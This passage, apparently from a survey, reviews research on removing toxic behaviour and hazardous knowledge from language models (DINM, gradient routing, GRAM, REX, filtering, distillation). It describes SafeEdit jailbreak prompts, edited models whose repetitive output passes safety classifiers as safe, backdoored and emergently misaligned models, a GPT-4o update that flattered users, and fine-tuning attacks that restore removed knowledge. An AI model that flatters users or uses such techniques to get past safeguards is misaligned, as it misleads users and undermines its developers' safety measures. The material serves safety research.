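Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, came closer to editing a behaviour the way ROME edits a fact. They use "toxic" more broadly than Lee and colleagues do, for any harmful answer, including advice on committing a crime.

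The SafeEdit benchmark combines 540 harmful questions from nine categories with 48 attack prompts meant to get past a model's refusals. One attack prompt offers the model a ten-dollar tip and supplies the opening words of the answer. Each combination comes with a safe answer written by GPT-4 and an unsafe one from an older OpenAI model. A classifier that is about 97% accurate labels an edited model's answers as safe or unsafe.

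Their editing method is DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring). It needs only one attack with its pair of answers, and works in two steps.

1. Choose the layer. The model processes the safe answer and the unsafe answer. DINM compares the resulting states after each layer ℓ and picks the layer where they are furthest apart:

   ℓ_toxic = argmax ‖h_safe − h_unsafe‖

2. Tune its value vectors. DINM trains only the second matrix of that layer's feed-forward part, for a few steps. The loss is

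   L = −c log P(safe answer | attack) + KL

   where c is a weight and the KL term measures how far the model's output on a harmless request has moved from the original.

DINM also appends a short instruction to every request, which begins "If the user's request is reasonable, give the correct answer".

The table shows the percentage of safe answers before and after the edit.

| Test | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after | Mistral, before | Mistral, after |
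|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attack used for the edit | 44.4 | 96.0 | 41.3 | 95.4 |
| The harmful question alone | 84.3 | 95.6 | 50.0 | 99.2 |
| Same question, different attack prompt | 22.0 | 77.3 | 47.2 | 95.0 |
| Different question, same attack prompt | 46.6 | 96.6 | 43.3 | 99.6 |
| Both different | 21.2 | 77.5 | 48.7 | 93.6 |

Edits to single facts rarely generalise this well. However, about half of the improvement came from the added instruction. The instruction alone raised the average over these five tests from 43.7% to 64.8% in Llama 2 and from 46.1% to 71.6% in Mistral, while the full method reached 88.6% and 96.6%. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the instruction out, and without it the edited models gave safe answers to only 52% and 61% of attacks in which both parts were new.

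Wang and colleagues also conclude that finding the toxic layer matters, because the average fell to 80.3% in Llama 2 and 67.9% in Mistral when they tuned a random layer instead. But in Llama 2, DINM chose layer 29 for 1,147 of the 1,350 test cases, whatever the kind of harm. The comparison is therefore mostly between one late layer and random ones, and using layer 29 every time might have worked as well. The distance between two states also tends to grow as more layers add to the residual stream, so comparing two harmless answers on different subjects might lead DINM to choose a similar layer.

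To see what the edit had changed, Wang and colleagues trained a probe on Mistral, as Lee and colleagues had done on GPT-2. DPO and ordinary fine-tuning barely changed the toxicity of the chosen region but did change the activations entering it, which agrees with the earlier finding. DINM did not change those activations and reduced the region's toxicity by 2.72%. Wang and colleagues interpret this as partial erasure but call the mechanism hypothetical.

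The contrast is less informative than it looks. DINM changes nothing below the matrix it tunes, so the activations entering that matrix on a given text stay the same. And a reduction of 2.72% seems too small to explain why nearly all attacks failed. A simpler explanation is that the edited layer learned to begin a refusal, which outweighs the unwanted behaviour without removing it, as an edit towards "I don't know" does with a fact. The side effects also support this. When asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, edited models usually apologised and said they had no opinions or biases.

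### Broken output that passes as safe

Wang and colleagues noticed that DINM tends to make a model repeat itself. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, found that this repetition can account for most of DINM's apparent success. If a model answers a question about hacking a cash machine with "Car. Car. Car. Car.", a safety classifier labels the answer safe because it contains nothing harmful.

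Researchers tested two methods on six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: DINM, which looks for a toxic layer and edits it, and FT-M, which fine-tunes a model towards the safe answer without looking for such a layer first. In one experiment, they applied DINM to 50 SafeEdit attacks, with ten training steps at a fairly high learning rate. Unsafe answers almost disappeared, but Llama 3, Mistral and Ministral produced almost nothing except repetition. Only Qwen2 avoided this problem.

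Dong and colleagues then varied the strength of the edit, using five learning rates and up to 15 steps. Stronger edits generally produced fewer unsafe answers but more repetition, while weak edits left the text readable but did little to reduce unsafe answers. The researchers use "pseudo-detoxification" for cases where unsafe answers are merely replaced by repetitive text, and from then on they counted both kinds of answer as failures. Their detector catches only extreme repetition, so this count could still miss other kinds of nonsense.

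They next tried to remove several behaviours from each model by editing it for ten attacks in turn and testing all ten after each edit. Failures fell steadily only in Llama 2. In Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen3, the accumulated edits caused severe repetition. In Ministral, the edits interfered with one another, and the number of unsafe answers rose. Qwen2 improved at first but got worse after the eighth edit. A developer trying to remove harmful behaviour in general would have to cover far more than ten cases.

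Dong and colleagues translated 100 attacks from English into Chinese, Spanish, French, Hindi, Bengali, Thai, Malay and Vietnamese, and made a separate edit for each attack. Two people checked some of the results for Qwen2, the model that had done best. The table gives their counts of unsafe answers out of 100.

| Method | Language of the edit | Language of the attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
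| DINM | English | English | 88 | 3 |
| DINM | Chinese | Chinese | 90 | 3 |
| DINM | English | Chinese | 90 | 2 |
| FT-M | English | English | 88 | 29 |
| FT-M | Chinese | Chinese | 90 | 82 |
| FT-M | English | Chinese | 90 | 41 |

On Qwen2, an English edit with DINM carried over to Chinese completely. With the other models, however, English edits mostly failed to carry over, and even edits made in the language of the attack were much less effective in Hindi and Bengali. Some edits to Ministral made it less safe. Oddly, with FT-M, an English edit worked better against Chinese attacks than a Chinese edit did, and Dong and colleagues don't explain why.

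Some of DINM's successes may be real, since Qwen2 kept giving readable refusals. But these results show that a high rate of safe answers is weak evidence of success until someone has read the answers. Trying to correct a bias can also shift the harm to other groups, which Xu and colleagues list as the characteristic failure of such attempts.

### Misbehaviour that fine-tuning added

Language models learn toxic language from their pretraining data. They learn other unwanted behaviours during fine-tuning, and these look easier to remove because a developer can compare the model before and after fine-tuning.

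Shone and Dunlap, who also used neurons to examine unlearned models, made this comparison neuron by neuron. They studied models that researchers had deliberately given a flaw. Some had a backdoor. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model misbehave much more widely, or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. The neurons behind the trained behaviour helped an auditor identify the flaw. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a similar search at OpenAI, which starts from the autoencoder features whose activations differ most between the two models.

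Shone and Dunlap also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had from the original training. This helps auditors, because a neuron's established meaning is a clue to the new behaviour, but it can make the behaviour harder to delete safely. If a backdoor works by activating neurons that the model also uses for ordinary text, deleting those neurons carries the same risk as deleting the "John" neuron. An edit would instead have to cut the connection that fine-tuning added between the trigger and those neurons.

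Belinkov is more optimistic in *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*. He argues that changing selected neurons can remove harmful behaviours precisely, but that the techniques need automation to get beyond simple tasks. Shone and Dunlap's results offer some support for controlling behaviour, though not for deleting it. Adding a neuron's value vector to the residual stream at inference time steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

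### Installing a behaviour and removing it

If fine-tuning mostly reuses parts the model already has, a very small change should be enough to alter its behaviour. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how small that change can be with Deletion Tuning, a method that teaches a model a skill only by setting some of its weights to zero.

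It works on the gate matrix of each feed-forward layer, which holds one of the two reading vectors of each neuron in a gated layer. Every weight W in the matrix gets a trainable number G, and during training the model uses

W · σ(αG)

in place of W. The factor σ(αG) lies between 0 and 1. As training goes on, α rises, which pushes the factor towards one end or the other. Finally, the method keeps each weight whose G is positive and sets the rest to zero. The value vectors never change, so the model learns only by altering when its neurons fire.

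The table compares this with ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights and with training a random 0.05% of them. The figures are percentages of mathematics problems solved.

| Model | Before | All weights | Random 0.05% | Deletion Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.2 | 60.5 | 58.6 | 54.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.3 | 83.2 | 83.1 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.2 | 51.9 | 51.2 | 52.3 |

In all these runs, Deletion Tuning zeroed fewer than 0.05% of the model's weights, or about three million in an 8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on earlier tasks stayed within one percentage point of the original in the Llama models, while the other methods lost up to 5.4 points.

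These experiments taught useful skills and did not test misbehaviour, though teaching a bad habit probably would not need a much larger change. They do not show that an equally small change could remove one. Lu and colleagues could teach the same skill through a random set of positions nearly as well as through a carefully learned set. The weights that change during training are therefore one of many sets that would have worked, and need not mark a unique place where the behaviour is stored.

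Suppose a model insults its user whenever some internal score passes 5, and ten groups of neurons could each add 6 to that score. Fine-tuning that activates one group makes the model insult users, and an edit that switches off that group stops the insults. But further fine-tuning could activate any of the other nine, so removing the ability would require disabling all ten. If the model instead learned toxicity during its original training, several groups may already be active, in which case switching off one would not stop the insults.

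Lu and colleagues' results also suggest that training mostly made the model more reliable at what it could already do sometimes. With 128 attempts at each problem in the same test, the untrained Llama 3 8B solved 95.3% of the problems at least once. Deletion Tuning raised that figure only to 99.6%, but it raised the success rate of a single attempt from 53% to 82%.

The surest way to remove a behaviour that came from fine-tuning is to restore the earlier weights, as OpenAI did when an update made GPT-4o flatter users. A developer who no longer has those weights, or who wants to keep the rest of the fine-tuning, can try a small edit. As with deleted facts, the fair test is to run a relearning attack on both the edited model and one that never had the behaviour, and see whether the edited model learns it faster.

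## Training knowledge into parts that can be removed

To edit a finished model, a developer must find the weights that hold the unwanted knowledge, and current methods do this poorly. Developers who control the training can avoid this search by choosing beforehand which weights will learn the hazardous material, then deleting those weights after training.

### Reserving weights before training

During training, a gradient shows how to change each weight so that the model predicts the text better. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) blocks some of these changes depending on what the text is about. Its removal procedure has three steps.

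1. Expand. Add new neurons to certain layers.
2. Route. Train the model from scratch. On chosen tokens in the unwanted text, slow or even reverse learning in the original neurons of those layers, so that the new neurons do most of the learning.
3. Ablate. Delete the new neurons, then train briefly on ordinary text to repair the damage.

The repair can be essential to making the deletion selective. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the prediction error by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary text. After 32 steps of repair and a short relearning attack with two virology examples, the remaining increase was 0.18 on virology text and 0.03 on ordinary text, so the deletion was selective but had lost most of its effect.

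In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues worked with Anthropic to develop an improved version called selective gradient masking. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, and in every block they reserved 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons and one of the 32 attention heads for biology. Each text's label determines how the model learns from it.

| Label | Weights used for the prediction | Weights that learn |
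|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | Reserved weights only |
| Not biology | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| No label | All | All |

For biology text, the method calculates every gradient as usual, then zeroes those of the unreserved weights before the update. Training on other text without the reserved weights teaches the model to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

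Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients at the neurons' activations, which still let the value vectors of ordinary neurons learn from the unwanted text. Masking the gradients of the weights instead prevents this.

### Why unlabelled text can end up in the right place

No classifier finds every hazardous document, and when a filter misses one, the model learns from it with all its weights. Reserved weights can limit the harm through an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Labelled virology text first trains the reserved neurons to recognise and predict virology. When the model later trains on unlabelled virology text, those neurons are active and already predict much of it, which leaves less error for the other weights to learn from.

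As in gradient ascent, the push on a one-token answer has size 1 − p, where p is the answer's probability. If the reserved neurons have raised p from 1% to 90%, about a tenth of the push remains, so the other weights still learn something, but much more slowly.

This explanation holds only if the reserved neurons are active on unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues tested an older design, DEMix, in which each text passes through either an ordinary or a reserved feed-forward network. Unlabelled text therefore went only through the ordinary network, and removal failed as soon as some labels were missing.

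To measure how much unwanted knowledge leaks into the remaining weights, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted material. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

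The missing labels in this experiment were random, which makes the problem easier. A real classifier might miss a whole type of document, such as laboratory notes that avoid the usual terms, and the reserved neurons might then never learn to recognise it. The Wikipedia experiment is more realistic because its labels came from an automatic classifier. The classifier gave each article only one topic, although articles on medicine or chemistry may also contain biology. Selective gradient masking left the model worse at biology than filtering out all articles labelled as biology did, and worse than filtering out medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well.

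The deletion was also hard to reverse by fine-tuning. Restoring the error on biology to that of an unfiltered model took 13 million biology tokens after unlearning with RMU, 85 million after training with the narrow filter, and 92 million after training with either the broad filter or selective gradient masking. The original training data contained about 137 million biology tokens, so the attacker had to teach the model much of the subject again.

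### Several removable subjects in one model

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to several subjects with a method called GRAM. Each feed-forward layer consists of a large core and a small extra module for each subject:

output = E_core(x) + Σᵢ mᵢ Eᵢ(x)

Here Eᵢ is the module for subject i, and mᵢ is 1 if the module is present and 0 if the developer has removed it. Since a feed-forward layer is a sum over neurons, a module is a group of neurons set aside for one subject. One training run with four modules gives 16 possible versions of the model.

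In an 800-million-parameter model, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The subjects were only partly separated during training, because the core also learned from about half of the batches on them. Even so, removing a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, and was similarly robust to fine-tuning on about half a million tokens.

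Roland and colleagues score a model on a removed subject by how far through training an ordinary model was when it predicted that subject equally well. With labels on only half the data, models scored 60% with GRAM and 85% with filtering. A model can score high on a subject it hasn't learned, because general knowledge of language is enough to predict much of any text. In their experiment with children's stories, a filtered model reached 65% on a topic it had never seen.

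A simpler alternative trains a model on filtered data, then adds each subject in a separate LoRA adapter that the developer can leave out. This did almost as well as GRAM when all the labels were present, but less well when half were missing or several adapters were active at once.

The results held from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. The gap between the removed and ordinary versions grew with size, but they caution in a blog post that larger models were still better than smaller ones at the removed subjects. The researchers also don't yet know how to add instruction training without weakening the separation. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, no production Claude model uses GRAM, and the company is not sure that any ever will.

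### Moving knowledge into new experts

Most developers already have a trained model and cannot easily train a new one from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes REX, a method for mixture-of-experts models that have already been trained. In these models, a router sends each token to a few experts.

1. Add experts. REX counts how often the router chooses each expert on hazardous and on general text. In every layer, it copies the eight experts with the largest difference and shrinks the originals' contribution to between 30% and 70%.
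2. Separate the knowledge. During further training, hazardous text can change only the new experts, and general text can change only the old ones. Extra loss terms teach the router to send hazardous tokens to the new experts.
3. Cut the new experts out. A light round of RMU then disrupts the hazardous knowledge in what remains.
4. Fine-tune before release. The developer puts the new experts back, fine-tunes the whole model and cuts them out again, so that any hazardous knowledge the experts regain leaves with them.

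The table shows accuracy on the biology part of WMDP, where guessing scores 25%. Jin and colleagues compared REX with nine unlearning methods, including RMU, NPO and gradient difference. "Best other method" means the lowest score among those of the nine that did not badly damage the model. The fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions.

| Model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
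|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| REX, experts cut out, no RMU | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| REX, experts cut out, with RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| Best other method | 44.1 | 37.4 | 28.6 |
| REX, fine-tuned with experts, then cut | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| REX, fine-tuned after the cut | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Best other method, fine-tuned | 76.0 | 75.6 | 60.8 |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the result of fine-tuning with the experts attached, which is the right test for the developer's own training before release. People who download the public model don't have the experts, so the relevant test for them is fine-tuning after the experts are removed. On that test, REX still beats every method that had not badly damaged the model, by 5 to 13 points. But in Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, accuracy returned almost exactly to its level before the RMU step. Fine-tuning seems to have undone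 the suppression and left only the effect of removing the experts, which had reduced the model's original lead over guessing by about a third.

This test was also mild because Jin and colleagues excluded life-science material from the fine-tuning data. An attacker would use biology text and might recover more. On cybersecurity, the cut models scored about 36% after fine-tuning, which was 4 to 5 points better than the best alternative on two models but no better on Gemma 4.

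It is also unclear how much knowledge REX moves. In four of the six experiments, the new experts did not change during step 2, so they contained only what they had copied. Jin and colleagues note that returning the experts to Qwen3.5 raises accuracy from 32.4% to 80.8%, and conclude that the knowledge is stored in them. But before the RMU step, removing them lowered accuracy by only 18.9 points. Much of the 48.4-point gain probably arises because the returned experts give hazardous tokens a route around the parts that RMU disrupted.

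### Filtering the training data

Filtering avoids the question of where knowledge is stored, because the model is never trained on most of the hazardous text. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter relied on a blocklist alone. They also tried a weaker version, in which a small classifier checked the suspect documents in the final training phase and returned harmless ones to the data. The checking took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

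The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the unlearning methods in the study. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't raise their scores, but it quickly undid Circuit Breakers. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't much training. They expect the shortage of good data to be a bigger obstacle for attackers, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

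Filtering training data appears less useful against unwanted behaviour than against unwanted knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained without toxic text and found that they were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. They suspect that a tendency to be abusive, unlike knowledge of precise facts, does not depend on a small number of particular documents.

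### Distilling an unlearned model

In distillation, a new model (the student) learns to reproduce the next-token probabilities of an existing model (the teacher). Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) use it in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* to transfer a model's wanted abilities to fresh weights.

Lee and colleagues' first experiment shows that training a model to match the outputs of one that never learned something is not enough to remove that knowledge. The student's starting weights also matter. The researchers trained one small model on English and another on English and Korean, then trained the bilingual model to match the English one's probabilities in both languages. The two models' outputs became almost indistinguishable, but when the researchers fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster. A student with random starting weights, trained to match the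 same English model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English model did.

A developer normally has no such clean model to copy. Lee and colleagues instead suppress the unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning method and use the result as the teacher. To save computation, their method UNDO starts the student from damaged weights rather than random ones:

θ_student = (1 − α)θ_teacher + αβN

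N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α sets how much of the old model to destroy. Larger values of α slow relearning but require more training to repair the student.

In small language and arithmetic models, UNDO's strongest settings were as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data. The results were weaker on the larger Gemma-2-2B, where UNDO slowed the relearning of WMDP knowledge but lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average. Other methods achieved a similar trade-off between resisting relearning and preserving MMLU scores. Lee and colleagues suspect the results were weaker because they trained the student on too little text, only 0.015% as much as the original model.

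### Costs and remaining gaps

| Method | What needs labels | Computation | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | Part of the training data | 5–6% more for equal general performance | 254 million |
| GRAM | Part of the training data | About one ordinary training run for all versions | 5 billion |
| REX | A collection of hazardous text | Up to 273 million more tokens, plus RMU | 35 billion |
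| Filtering | All the training data | Under 1% extra, but one full run per version | 6.9 billion |
| UNDO | About 0.01% of the training data | 60–80% of retraining | 2 billion |

Choosing the location or filtering the data in advance works only for dangers the developer has already thought of. If a new danger is discovered after training, the knowledge behind it may be anywhere in the model. REX and distillation can still be used then, but they have the weakest results on realistic tests. The strongest evidence for reserved weights comes from very small models. Shilov and colleagues measured only prediction error because their models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP.

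None of these methods stops a model from using information that someone supplies later. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered biothreat questions well. Adding Circuit Breakers prevented this, but no defence survived fine-tuning combined with such passages. If the passage gives the answer, the attacker has already found it and the model may add little. The danger is greater if the model can combine many documents into a plan. In an online discussion of the work by Roland and colleagues, one participant argued that removal still helps in that case, because the model would have to process millions of tokens of virology to replace the missing knowledge.

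Models that are already public remain a problem. REX can produce a safer copy of Qwen3.5, but anyone who downloaded the original still has all its experts.
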